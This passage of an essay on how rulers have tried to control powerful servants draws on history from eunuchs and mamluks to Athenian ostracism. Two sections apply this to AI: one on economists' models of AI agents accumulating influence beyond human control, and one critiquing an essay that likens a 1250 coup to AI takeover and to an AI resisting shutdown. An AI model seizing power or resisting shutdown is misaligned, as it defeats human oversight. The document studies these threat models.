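Some rulers looked for able servants who could never replace them. Emperors in China, Rome and Byzantium gave important posts to eunuchs, many of whom had come to court as slaves or as boys from poor families. Eunuchs could not have children, and men from good families despised them. Byzantine custom also barred them from the throne because an emperor had to be physically whole.

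The advantage was clearest in war. In 540 the Goths in Italy offered to make the Byzantine general Belisarius their ruler. He only pretended to accept, to get into their capital, but the emperor Justinian had reason to worry about what he might do next time. In the 550s Justinian gave a large army to Narses, who was not going to become emperor because he was a eunuch, and Narses finished the conquest of Italy.

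Eunuchs could also take the blame for unpopular decisions, as the sociologist Keith Hopkins argued. Eutropius, a chamberlain, more or less ran the eastern Roman government for the young emperor Arcadius. In 399 a rebellious general demanded Eutropius's removal, so Arcadius, who kept his throne, banished him and later had him executed.

One weakness of the arrangement was that eunuchs still had families. From AD 135 the Han emperors let them pass noble titles to adopted sons. The warlord Cao Cao's father was one of these adopted sons, and in 220 Cao Cao's son ended the Han dynasty and took the throne. In Byzantium, the eunuch John the Orphanotrophos helped make his brother emperor in 1034 and his nephew emperor in 1041, but the nephew then exiled him.

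The failure was worse when eunuchs had soldiers. In the late eighth century, after a series of revolts by generals, the Tang emperors of China put eunuchs in command of the palace army. During the next century eunuchs chose most of the emperors and murdered at least one. In 835 the emperor Wenzong backed a plot to kill the leading eunuchs, but the eunuchs discovered it, and their troops killed more than a thousand people in the capital. Wenzong stayed on the throne but had even less power than before. The eunuchs lost control only when they were massacred in 903 by a warlord, who overthrew the dynasty four years later.

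Wei Zhongxian, the most notorious eunuch of the Ming dynasty, ran the secret police and terrorised officials in the 1620s, but his power depended on one emperor's favour. When that emperor died in 1627, his successor dismissed Wei within months, and Wei hanged himself. The Tang emperors, by contrast, could not dismiss the eunuchs who commanded the army.

### Roman slaves and freedmen

Wealthy Romans had a similar problem on a smaller scale when they wanted skilled people to run their shops, ships, workshops and banks. They often used slaves. Under Roman law, a free agent usually could not acquire property or rights directly for his employer, but whatever a slave acquired belonged to the owner at once.

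An owner could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, which might include money, goods and even other slaves. The slave traded with it as if it were his own, but it legally belonged to the owner, who could take it back. Many owners let slaves buy their freedom out of the fund, which gave the slaves a reason to make it grow. Owners could also whip slaves or sell their children, so even slaves who were good at business were hardly partners.

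The owner's liability depended on how closely he was involved. If he ordered a deal, he owed the whole debt. He was also fully liable if he had appointed the slave to run a shop or ship and the deal fell within that job. If the slave traded with the fund on his own account, creditors could claim only up to the fund's value, plus anything the owner had gained from the deal. When valuing the fund, the owner could first deduct whatever the slave owed him.

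Suppose a fund contains 1,000 coins' worth of trading stock, and the slave owes 300 to his owner and 1,500 to outsiders. The owner deducts his 300, and the outsiders share the remaining 700 and cannot touch the owner's other property. If the owner knew about the trading, however, he could lose his right to be paid first. Everyone would then share the stock in proportion to their claims, so the owner would get about 167 and the outsiders 833. Limited liability made it safer to delegate to a slave who understood the business better than his owner did, while the risk of losing priority gave owners a reason not to look too closely at the trading.

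The fund did not stop slaves from losing other people's money. In the late second century, a slave named Callistus ran a bank in Rome for his master, Carpophorus, and fellow Christians deposited their savings because they trusted Carpophorus's name. The money disappeared. Callistus fled to the port and boarded a ship, then jumped into the sea when he saw his master coming. Sailors pulled him out, and Carpophorus put him to work on a treadmill. Callistus later became bishop of Rome. The story comes from his bitter rival Hippolytus, so the details may be unfair.

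Roman emperors similarly ran part of the government through slaves and freedmen (former slaves). Freedmen could not take the throne, so they were safer in charge of the treasury than senators, who might have become rivals. Under Claudius, who ruled from 41 to 54, the freedman Pallas handled finances and Narcissus handled correspondence. In 48, Claudius's wife Messalina went through a wedding ceremony with a senator, apparently as part of a plot. According to Tacitus, Narcissus took command of the imperial guard for a day and had her killed before Claudius could change his mind. Narcissus probably saved Claudius, but he did so by taking the decision away from him.

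Both freedmen grew enormously rich, and senators who had to flatter them hated it. The freedmen lost their positions soon after Claudius died, which suggests that they had little power independent of him. Over the following decades, emperors gave most of the top secretarial posts to equestrians, the rank below senators.

Freedmen could not become emperor, but they could still kill one. After Domitian executed his secretary Epaphroditus, others in the household began to fear for themselves. In 96 Stephanus, a freedman steward facing a charge of theft, stabbed Domitian to death in a plot that also involved the emperor's chamberlain. The plotters had good reason to think they would be safer under someone else, and they chose an elderly senator, Nerva, to replace him.

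### What principal–agent economics can say about AI

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed economists' work on delegation, consulted several economists, and concluded that the work was less useful than it looked for showing how dangerous it is to employ a very capable machine. Some writers on AI have hoped to use it for that purpose.

They started from a dispute about agency rents, which are whatever an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to make him do the job. Rents arise because the principal cannot watch the agent perfectly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that only roughly match what people want, and some of them seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this would require enormous agency rents, which the economic literature gave no reason to expect. Christiano answered that ordinary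 rents would be enough, because AI systems could save them up, gain a growing share of influence over the future, and perhaps use it against people later.

Carlier and Davidson found that economic models fit the first part of Christiano's story. Rents tend to rise as tasks get more complex and harder to monitor. They tend to fall when agents compete, and AI systems might compete fiercely because they are easy to copy. But the models don't cover what agents do with their rents. Carlier and Davidson suggested looking at slaves who had earned rents. The *peculium* is one example, and the Roman owner's main protection was that he could take it back.

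Another worry is that an AI will do something harmful that its designers never thought of. Most economic models rule this out because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about an example loosely based on one in a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a system is rewarded for cutting carbon dioxide. Its owner expects it to capture carbon, but it finds a chemical reaction that would also kill everyone. Garrett said such a case is easy to model, and that economists have paid it little attention because the result is so obvious. People disagree about how likely the owner is to overlook the reaction, and a model can't show that.

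There is also little work on principals who reason less well than their agents. Carlier and Davidson found only two such papers. The models of dictators don't address this case either. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier knows more than the ruler about one fact, the strength of the enemy, but the ruler understands that the vizier might lie and why, so he can protect himself by hiring someone less clever. A ruler who could not imagine what the vizier might do would not know that he needed protection.

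Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that institutions might not be able to do that with advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson thought the assumption reasonable while AI is about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They added that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would quickly notice and stop using them. The Tang emperors are a reason to doubt that people could always stop. Wenzong knew he could not control his eunuchs, but by then they commanded the palace army and he could not get rid of them.

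## Relying on bodyguards and slave soldiers

A ruler who wants protection has to arm somebody, as the Tang emperors armed their eunuchs. But a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Modern dictators face this problem too. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count that attributes more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002 to coups.

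McMahon and Slantchev pointed out that a general who seizes power also takes over the war. They thought most writers on the subject had overlooked this when assuming that stronger enemies make the dilemma worse because the ruler then needs a bigger army.

### When an outside threat helps

In their model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards has to fight an outside enemy. The general's competence is θ and his resources are m, so his army has a strength of θm. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1 and the enemy a strength of T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength. A coup therefore succeeds with probability θm/(θm + 1), and the army beats the enemy with probability θm/(θm + T). Holding the throne is worth 1 to the general,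 his present position is worth b, and a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

T ≥ (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)].

McMahon and Slantchev illustrated the model with b = 0.25 and c = 0.3. Suppose the army has strength 4, so a coup would succeed 80% of the time. Against an enemy of strength 1, the army would also win 80% of the time. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 to the general, while loyalty is worth only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so he rebels. Against an enemy of strength 4, he would win only half the time. A coup is then worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal.

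A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can avoid coups altogether. Against the strong enemy, an army of strength 4 is safe. Against the weak one, the ruler has to limit the army's strength to about 2.2, even though a larger army would defend the country better. The risk of a coup arises when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, which is likely, since watching the enemy is part of his job. The table gives the ruler's chance of surviving, using the same numbers and a general sixteen times as competent as the ruler.

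| Strength of the army | Enemy turns out weak | Enemy turns out strong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | General loyal, ruler survives 69% of the time | General loyal, ruler survives 35% of the time |
| 4 | Coup, ruler survives 4% of the time | General loyal, ruler survives 50% of the time |

In this model, coups come from the ruler's uncertainty about the threat. A ruler who is fairly sure that the enemy is weak keeps the army small and risks defeat. If the ruler expects a strong enemy, the army will be larger, though usually a little smaller than the ideal as a precaution, and the ruler risks a coup if the danger was exaggerated.

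McMahon and Slantchev also disagreed with Egorov and Sonin about incompetent servants, arguing that a ruler should always choose the ablest general and then limit how many troops he gets, because troops cost money and their model treats talent as free. They advised choosing the general from a group that already does well under the regime, as Saddam Hussein did when he filled his security forces with Sunni Arabs.

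Some evidence supports the model. Coups are rarer when a country is at war or in an international crisis, when the ruler and the army can both see how serious the danger is. But soldiers at the front also have fewer chances to plot, which could also explain the pattern. The model also assumes that a coup is the only way to betray a ruler, but an army can stand aside, as Egypt's generals did in 2011 when crowds demanded that President Mubarak resign. The generals then took over the government.

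An older Egyptian case fits the model badly. In 1220, with a crusading army in the port of Damietta, a group of officers conspired against Sultan al-Kamil. He needed them for the war, so he bought them off with money and land. After the crusaders left, he exiled the conspirators and gave their land to his slave soldiers (Lev 2023, *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*).

### How military slavery was meant to produce loyalty

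Choosing generals from a privileged group gives them a reason to protect the regime. Military slavery relies instead on outsiders, who are thought safest because they have nothing except what the ruler gives them. Muslim rulers began to raise armies of these slave soldiers, called *mamluks* (from the Arabic for "owned"), on a large scale in the ninth century.

Thirteenth-century Egypt got its slave soldiers from merchants who bought boys outside the Muslim world, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Islamic law forbade enslaving freeborn Muslims, so the boys had to be foreigners. They were young enough to retrain, and in Egypt they had no relatives to favour or plot with. The historian Ibn Khaldun, quoted in Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate*, wrote that merchants brought them in batches, like sand-grouse to water, and that government buyers bid more than the boys were worth "to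 intensify loyalty".

The boys then spent years in barracks, where they converted to Islam and learned to ride and fight. Their comrades replaced their brothers, and the master who fed and taught them replaced their father. When they finished, he freed them, which gave them a reason to be grateful and the prospect of a career. A successful officer received an *iqta*, the right to collect the revenue from a piece of land. The sultan could take it back at any time, and it returned to the state when the officer died. The officer's sons were freeborn Muslims, so they could not follow him into the corps. Each sultan therefore had to buy new boys, who would owe their position to him.

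The system had two weaknesses from the start. A mamluk was loyal to the man who had bought and freed him, and the master's son could not inherit that loyalty. Mamluks who had grown up together in a barracks also trusted one another, which helped them conspire as well as fight.

### The murdered caliphs of Samarra

The caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled from 833 to 842, built up a large guard of Turkish slaves and freedmen. They clashed with the people of Baghdad, so in 836 he moved the court and the guard up the Tigris to a new capital, Samarra. He gave the Turks their own districts and bought slave women for them to marry, so that they would not mix with the townspeople.

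The separation worked, but it left the caliphs living among soldiers whose only ties were to one another. Al-Mutawakkil, who became caliph in 847, tried to weaken the Turkish commanders, and in 861 he ordered officials to confiscate the estates of one of them, Wasif. He had also publicly humiliated his eldest son, al-Muntasir, who had reason to fear for his place as heir. That December, Turkish guards killed al-Mutawakkil during a drinking party and made al-Muntasir caliph.

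Al-Muntasir died six months later. The commanders chose the next caliph, al-Musta'in, but he fell out with them and fled to Baghdad, and they fought a civil war to replace him with al-Mu'tazz. Al-Musta'in abdicated in 866, and al-Mu'tazz had him killed. In 869 the soldiers demanded back pay from al-Mu'tazz, who had no money. His mother refused to help, although she had hidden a fortune. The soldiers deposed him, and he died in their custody. His successor, al-Muhtadi, lasted less than a year before the soldiers killed him too. Four caliphs had died violently in nine years, or five if al-Muntasir was poisoned, as rumoured.

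The ruler's power to take back what he had given was the first safeguard to fail. Al-Mutawakkil may have had every right to Wasif's estates, but by threatening to take them he gave the commanders a reason to strike first. The barrier against inheritance also failed. Salih, the son of Wasif, and Musa, the son of another Turkish general, were two of the most powerful commanders in 869 and 870.

The killings stopped after 870. The new caliph was mostly a figurehead, but his brother al-Muwaffaq got on well with the commanders and led them against the Zanj, rebel slaves who held much of southern Iraq until 883. McMahon and Slantchev's model would predict better behaviour from soldiers facing such an obvious enemy. But al-Muwaffaq may deserve as much credit, since he fought alongside the troops and made sure they were paid.

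### Egypt after 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, a great-nephew of Saladin, ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249. He created a regiment of mamluks called the Bahriyya and began a large building project on an island in the Nile, where he housed them. He died in November 1249, while King Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and the eunuch in charge of his mamluks kept the death secret and sent for his son Turanshah, who was living far away on the upper Tigris.

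Turanshah arrived in February 1250. By April the Egyptians had destroyed the French army and captured Louis. Turanshah had been giving posts to his own followers and had reportedly threatened the older officers, and in early May his father's mamluks killed him.

Personal loyalty was the safeguard that failed in Egypt. The Bahriyya had served al-Salih until he died, but they owed Turanshah nothing, and he was about to promote other men over them. The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument well. Before April, anyone who killed the sultan would have had to face the French in the middle of a succession crisis. By May the danger had mostly passed. The French still held Damietta, but the Egyptians could trade the captive Louis IX for it. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) argues that the king's captivity gave the mamluks the right circumstances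 to murder Turanshah.

The mamluks first gave the throne to Shajar al-Durr, who was herself a former slave. Three months later she had to marry the army's commander, Aybak, who became sultan alongside a six-year-old from Saladin's family who ruled in name only. Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya regiment killed in 1254, and many of its members fled to Syria. In 1257 Shajar al-Durr arranged Aybak's murder and was soon killed herself. Aybak's mamluk Qutuz then took power and in 1260 defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut, in Palestine. Conspirators murdered him on the way home, and one of them, Baybars of the Bahriyya, became sultan.

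Mamluk sultans ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. There were 47 of them in 267 years, an average reign of 5.7 years. Each had the same problem as al-Salih, since his mamluks were loyal to him but would not necessarily obey his son. A new sultan usually pushed out his predecessor's men and promoted his own. When he died, a senior commander often let the son reign for a while and then replaced him.

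The rule against inheritance was weakest for the throne itself. Descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, held it for most of the century after 1279, although many were boys whom the commanders controlled. In the lower ranks, the rule held well enough that sultans were still buying recruits at the end of the sultanate. The system therefore lasted for the soldiers as a group, but it endangered whichever of them was sultan.

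Historians disagree about how violent the early Mamluk state was. Beaumont (2004) quotes Winslow Clifford, who argued that violence never held the state together. In Clifford's view, the leading men shared resources and rotated power in ways designed to prevent fighting. Such arrangements could coexist with the murders of sultans, but would have left less trace in the chronicles than the murders did.

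### The janissaries

From the late fourteenth century, Ottoman officials visited Christian villages, mainly in the Balkans, and levied boys from the sultan's own subjects for his service. The boys converted to Islam, and most worked for Turkish farming families until they learned the language. The most promising entered the palace, and some of these became grand vizier. Most of the others became janissaries, the sultan's salaried infantry. Janissaries were not supposed to practise a trade or to marry before they retired, and their sons could not join.

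The ban on marriage was the first rule to weaken. During the sixteenth century the sultans let more and more janissaries marry, and those with sons wanted places in the corps for them. The government needed more infantry with firearms for its long wars, so it admitted the sons and then other freeborn Muslims. The corps grew from about 13,000 men in the 1560s to more than 37,000 in 1609. Officials therefore had less need to levy boys from villages, and the levy died out over the following century.

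At about the same time, the janissaries' wages began to buy less, because the government reduced the silver in its coins in the 1580s. In 1589 the soldiers marched on the palace and forced the sultan to hand over the officials they blamed, who were executed. Many janissaries took up trades to make a living. By the eighteenth century the corps's rolls included many shopkeepers and craftsmen, and people bought and sold the certificates that entitled a soldier to his pay. The corps had been designed to have no interests of its own, but its members now had families, businesses and privileges to protect.

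The janissaries were most dangerous to sultans who tried to replace them. In 1622 they rebelled against Osman II, who was rumoured to be planning a new army, and he was murdered. In 1807 they helped depose Selim III, who had started one. Some historians, including Baki Tezcan, see such revolts as a rough limit on the sultan's power, because janissaries often acted with judges and townspeople. But the revolts also protected the corps from reforms the empire needed.

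Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, spent eighteen years preparing to move against the janissaries. He put loyal officers in charge of the corps, looked after the artillerymen and won over the leading religious scholars. In June 1826 he announced a new drilled force, and the janissaries mutinied as he expected. His gunners shelled their barracks, thousands of men died, and he abolished the corps. Two years later Russia attacked, and Mahmud had to fight with a half-trained army and lost.

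### Guards who served for pay

The soldiers of Rome's Praetorian Guard were free men who earned much more than ordinary legionaries. Emperors housed them in a camp on the edge of the city. New emperors usually gave each man a bonus, so the guard profited from a change of emperor. In March 193 guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and offered the throne to the highest bidder. According to the historian Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time, one candidate bid from inside the camp and another, Didius Julianus, shouted his offers from outside the wall. Julianus won by offering 25,000 sesterces a man.

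The guardsmen were strong enough to take Rome but not to defeat the frontier armies. When Septimius Severus marched on the city from the Danube, they gave up without a fight, and the Senate had Julianus executed after about nine weeks on the throne. High pay had not made the guardsmen loyal, and they had given little thought to who might later march against them. Severus ordered them to parade unarmed, dismissed them all, and recruited a new guard from his own legions.

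Carthage relied on hired soldiers in its first war with Rome, which it lost in 241 BC. It then owed back pay to about 20,000 men, while Rome was demanding a large indemnity. The Carthaginians gathered the soldiers in one place and asked them to accept less. According to the Greek historian Polybius, Carthage hired men of many nations so that they would find it hard to conspire. This no longer protected Carthage once the soldiers shared a grievance, and nobody could calm them down because nobody spoke all their languages.

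The soldiers mutinied, Carthage's Libyan subjects joined them, and the war that followed lasted more than three years. The soldiers had good reason to act when they did, because Carthage needed them much less after the peace, and once they had gone home they would have had no way to make it pay them.

### Reigns in Europe and the Islamic world

These cases are famous because they went wrong. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney 2013) looks more broadly, comparing the reigns of Christian kings in Western Europe with those of rulers in the Islamic world between about 700 and 1500. The two groups' reigns were about equally long on average in the eighth century and remained similar until some time in the tenth. After that, European kings stayed on the throne longer and longer compared with sultans, partly because they became less likely to be overthrown.

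Blaydes and Chaney attributed this to how each side raised its armies. The kings who came after the western Roman Empire collected little tax, which Blaydes and Chaney say is why Charlemagne required landholders to supply troops. To escape this duty, small landholders joined their land to that of larger ones, which strengthened the great lords. Kings also needed armoured horsemen, whose equipment was expensive, and paid many of them in land. A baron with his own land and soldiers could bargain with his king, and groups of barons eventually forced kings to accept limits on their power, as in Magna Carta. A king who had accepted limits was less of a threat to his nobles, so they had less reason to depose him.

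A sultan who imported slave soldiers, known as mamluks, did not need local landowners to fight for him. The landowners had little to bargain with, and nobody could restrain him by ordinary political means. The *Online Appendix for "The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise"* presents a simple model of this argument. One important variable is the share of land that soldiers control whatever the ruler does. That share would be large for barons and close to zero for mamluks, since the sultan could revoke their grants. Revocable grants were supposed to keep mamluks obedient, but they may have made sultans less secure by leaving mamluks with no safe position short of controlling the throne. Blaydes and Chaney suggested that reliance on mamluks might explain why the Glorious Revolution, in which Parliament replaced a king and limited his successors, happened in England and not in Egypt.

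Social scientists have cited this work hundreds of times, but historians have almost entirely ignored it, according to a 2025 post on Broadstreet. Many medieval historians no longer use the word "feudalism". Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that it had too many definitions, some of which would cover places as different as twelfth-century Germany and tsarist Russia. In 1994 Susan Reynolds argued that later lawyers had largely invented the neat exchange of land for military service between lord and vassal. The post also points out that the work gets its timing wrong, since rulers were relying on levies long before Charlemagne and the massed cavalry charge dates from the late eleventh or early twelfth century.

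The post nevertheless defends using the word for a distinctive system of government in Europe between about 1000 and 1300. The dispute matters less for the main finding about the length of reigns, which doesn't depend on the system's name, than for the explanation of that finding. If few soldiers held land in return for service, barons must have got their bargaining power some other way.

A harder problem is that Europe and the Islamic world differed in much more than their armies. Primogeniture spread in Europe during the same centuries, and Kokkonen and Sundell found that it greatly reduced a monarch's risk of being overthrown. It is hard to separate the effects of inheritance rules from those of armies by comparing two regions. The Ottomans also fit the argument poorly, although most of their history falls after 1500. They relied on slave soldiers for centuries, and the janissaries helped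 remove several sultans, yet the same family stayed on the throne until 1922.

### The coup of 1250 as an AI takeover

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a humorous but well-researched essay from 2025, presents the Egyptian coup as a precedent for AI seizing power from people. It compares the buying and training of mamluks to how AI companies try to produce capable, obedient systems. In its account, the mamluks obeyed perfectly at first while gradually gaining more of the state's power. When Turanshah threatened to remove their leaders, they killed him, much as an AI might resist being shut down. They later gained control of their own recruitment and training, which the essay likens to an AI that can copy and improve itself without human help. It concludes that initial loyalty is no guarantee of lasting loyalty.

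The Egyptian evidence supports that conclusion, but the beginning was less orderly than the essay suggests. About a decade before the coup, al-Salih lost Damascus while fighting his relatives in Syria, and his army fell apart. Lev lists mamluks, household slaves and eunuchs among those who deserted him. Baybars, the future sultan, was one of the few who stayed with him in prison. The desertions show that buying and training a soldier did not guarantee his obedience, even to his own master. They don't prove that the Bahriyya were disloyal to al-Salih, because he had not yet established them in Egypt.

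Lev also describes the Bahriyya as a small corps that lacked cohesion and eventually broke up. Mamluks spent much of the decade after 1250 killing one another, which supports this description. It is therefore misleading to picture them as a united class of servants carrying out a long plan. Free men also sought the throne. El-Merheb identifies the army commander Fakhr al-Din, who came from a prominent family, as one of those who tried to seize power after al-Salih died.

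The killers may not have betrayed the wishes of their old master, al-Salih. He reportedly told his deputy in Cairo, Husam al-Din, that no good would come of his son Turanshah, and asked him to keep the throne vacant and let the caliph in Baghdad choose a successor. When Husam al-Din suggested sending for Turanshah, al-Salih shouted that he would bring his son to Egypt only to kill him. Much of this was recorded by the historian Ibn Wasil, whose friend and patron was Husam al-Din. Husam al-Din later served the new regime, so he had a motive to claim that al-Salih had never wanted his son to rule.

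The essay says that al-Salih's dynasty took no precautions, which seems inconsistent with the safeguards it describes. Some members of the family also saw the danger early. In 1230, when al-Salih was governing Egypt for his absent father, he bought mamluks, 1,000 by one account and 400 by another. His stepmother wrote to his father that al-Salih was preparing to seize the country. His father arrested several of al-Salih's men, tried to recover the money and sent him into exile. His father worried about a disloyal son who owned soldiers, and seems to have given less thought to what the soldiers might do without an owner.

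The essay's other major claim is that the takeover turned out well. It describes Mamluk Cairo as a place of human flourishing and quotes Ibn Khaldun, who thought God had sent the Mamluks to rescue Islam. Cairo was one of the great cities of the medieval world, and the victory at Ayn Jalut was real. But Lev notes that the army in that battle was a diverse Muslim force, so the Mamluks do not deserve all the credit for winning it. Ibn Khaldun had worked for the Mamluks as a judge, and he was praising them for defending the faith, so his praise is little evidence of how they treated Egyptian villagers.

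Rural Egypt did much worse than Cairo's monuments suggest. After the Black Death reached England in the 1340s, labour became scarce and wages eventually rose. The plague also struck Egypt, but the historian Stuart Borsch has argued that the irrigation system there decayed and the countryside grew poorer. He largely blamed how the Mamluks held land. They lived mostly in Cairo and kept an estate only until they died or the sultan moved them, so they had little reason to spend money on canals that someone else would soon control.

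## Limiting someone who already holds power

A Mamluk officer who wanted to stop a sultan usually had to kill him, and then faced the same problem with the next one. Other groups have restrained a king, a magistrate or the strongest man in camp without removing him. Their main advantage was numbers, which helped only if enough of them acted together.

### Foragers and would-be chiefs

Chimpanzees have dominant males, and most large human societies have rulers, but small bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers generally have nobody who can give orders. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that keeping it that way takes constant effort. People in these bands are as inclined to dominate as anyone else, but they fear being dominated, so they join forces against any man who tries. Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers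 jointly dominate their would-be leader.

When a man tries to dominate a foraging band, the others usually begin with gossip and cool greetings, then criticise or mock him. If that fails, they may ignore his orders, stop speaking to him, move camp without him or expel him. As a last resort they kill him. When the anthropologist Richard Lee asked the !Kung of the Kalahari about headmen, one man answered that of course they had them, since "each of us is headman over himself".

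Boehm noticed that foragers face a dilemma when choosing a leader, because a band needs able people but the most successful and forceful hunter is also the most likely to become bossy. They deal with it partly by expecting leaders to be modest, even-tempered and so generous that some end up poorer than their followers. Arapaho chiefs in North America hated being expected to be strong with whites and humble at home.

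The milder punishments are easy to reverse, which is useful when the group has made a mistake. The American anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, an Inuit band in Arctic Canada. When visiting sportsmen ruined one of the band's two canoes and asked to borrow the other, she angrily argued with the sportsmen. Her anger frightened the Utku, who hardly visited her for months. They relented after someone explained that she had been trying to protect them.

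Killing a leader is more dangerous for everyone. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) cites several reports of such killings, including one of a Yaruro chief in South America who was killed for making his own deals with outsiders. A whole community can easily kill a leader who has no bodyguards. It is much harder where clans avenge their members, unless the leader's own clan kills him.

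Reports of this behaviour are scarce, so Boehm used whatever cases he could find rather than a careful sample. The cases show that bands on several continents have restrained domineering men, but not how often such attempts failed. Equality in these bands was also mainly between adult men, many of whom dominated their wives.

### Wrangham's execution hypothesis

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks that people killed bullies for so long that humans became less prone to reactive aggression, the hot-tempered kind, as opposed to planned violence. Domesticated mammals tend to have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild relatives, and breeding foxes only for tameness has produced similar changes. Human fossils from Morocco, about 315,000 years old, also have shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive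 Aggression*, took this as a sign that hot-tempered men had begun to leave fewer descendants. He called the process self-domestication because no other species was controlling it.

Wrangham compared nine possible explanations. One was that women preferred gentler men, but this doesn't explain how they could have refused a violent man who was used to getting his way. Weapons would have made bullies easier to kill, but they probably came too early to explain a change found only in our own species. He favoured language, which let weaker men agree on a plan and kill a stronger one at little risk to themselves.

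In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) conceded three problems with his argument. Nobody had worked out formally when followers gain by killing a leader, who may be useful to them. Nobody knows how often early humans executed anyone. Chimpanzees also sometimes gang up to kill members of their own group, yet they remain aggressive. Wrangham replied to this last problem by saying that chimpanzees can't plan such attacks in advance, but the date when humans became able to plan them is a guess.

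Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, rejected the comparison with domesticated animals. They argued that humans evolved more like other highly social mammals, and that the important change was in emotional control. People can suppress their anger or work themselves up, as the situation requires. Human brains also grew during most of our evolution, whereas domestication usually shrinks an animal's brain. If they are right, Wrangham's biological account is doubtful, but Boehm's account of how living bands behave doesn't depend on it.

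### Audits and ostracism in Athens

Athens had tens of thousands of citizens, too many to rely on gossip, so it used fixed procedures. Every official had to submit accounts at the end of his term. According to Aristotle, auditors chosen by lot checked the accounts and brought the official before a jury, which could make him repay ten times what he had stolen or taken in bribes. For three days afterwards, any citizen could submit a complaint about his conduct. Until he had passed this review, he could not leave the country or give away his property.

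The audit was enforceable because by then the official no longer had authority to obstruct it. For a general, it might come too late, so the Athenians voted about ten times a year on whether their generals were doing well, and could remove them and put them on trial. In 430 BC they dismissed and fined Pericles, although he was their most experienced leader. They soon elected him again.

Ostracism dealt with men who were dangerous but had not necessarily broken any law. Once a year the assembly decided whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, citizens came to the marketplace about two months later, each with a name scratched on a piece of broken pottery. At least 6,000 had to vote, although one ancient writer thought the rule was 6,000 votes against a single man. The man with the most votes had to leave for ten years. He kept his property and its income, and could return afterwards as a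 full citizen.

These mild terms made it easier to obey than to fight. A man who resisted risked everything he owned, and his family was usually still in Athens. His opponents might each have been afraid to move against him first, but the procedure let them all vote on the same day without having to sign their names.

Organised groups could exploit ostracism. Archaeologists found 190 sherds in a well, all bearing the name of the statesman Themistocles but written by only about fourteen people, so someone had probably prepared them to hand out to voters. In about 416 BC, two rivals, Nicias and Alcibiades, each feared being ostracised. According to Plutarch, they combined their supporters and had a third politician, Hyperbolus, ostracised instead. The Athenians never used ostracism again.

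### The doge's oath

The doge of Venice served for life, so the nobles could not limit his power by waiting for his term to end. Besides electing him by their long mixture of votes and lots, they made him swear an oath that listed what he could not do. He could not own land abroad, for example, and could open letters from foreign rulers only with his councillors present. After each doge died, a committee revised the oath for his successor and closed any loopholes the dead doge had found.

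From 1501, three inquisitors also examined each doge's conduct after his death, and his heirs had to pay any fine. They fined the family of Leonardo Loredan, who died in 1521, because he had not lived grandly enough for the office. A doge who cared about his children therefore had a reason to behave even in his last years, when he had little else to fear.

An oath is only useful if someone enforces it. Smith and Al-Bawwab (*Constraining Elites*, 2016) argued that the Venetian rules needed no outside enforcer because the nobles had reasons to watch and restrain one another. A noble who let the doge's family grow too powerful reduced his own family's chances. The doge also had no private army. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted in 1355 to make himself prince, he had to recruit helpers, some of them talked, and the Council of Ten had him beheaded within days. The Council was dangerous too, and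 in 1457 it forced the aged doge Francesco Foscari to abdicate. But its members served for only a year at a time and could not be re-elected immediately.

### Magna Carta's twenty-five barons

The English barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in June 1215 also tried to make it enforceable. They were to choose twenty-five barons to guard it. If the king or his officials broke the charter, four of the twenty-five would ask him to put things right. If he did nothing for forty days, the whole group could seize his castles and lands, with help from anyone in the country, until he made amends. They had to spare the king and his family, and afterwards everyone was to obey him as before.

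The barons could threaten this because they had soldiers of their own, which Blaydes and Chaney saw as the basis of limits on European kings. Yet the arrangement failed within about three months. Almost all of the twenty-five were John's enemies, so the men judging whether he had broken the charter stood to gain by seizing his castles. They had no punishment milder than civil war. John could also turn to Pope Innocent III, whom he had made his overlord in 1213. In August 1215 Innocent declared the charter void. By the autumn John was fighting with foreign mercenaries, and the barons had offered his crown to a French prince.

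John died in October 1216. The men governing for his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter without the enforcement clause, to win the rebels back. In 1225 Henry issued it again in return for a tax, and that version lasted. The barons' later influence came more from the king's need for money than from the right to seize castles.

### Genoa hires an outsider

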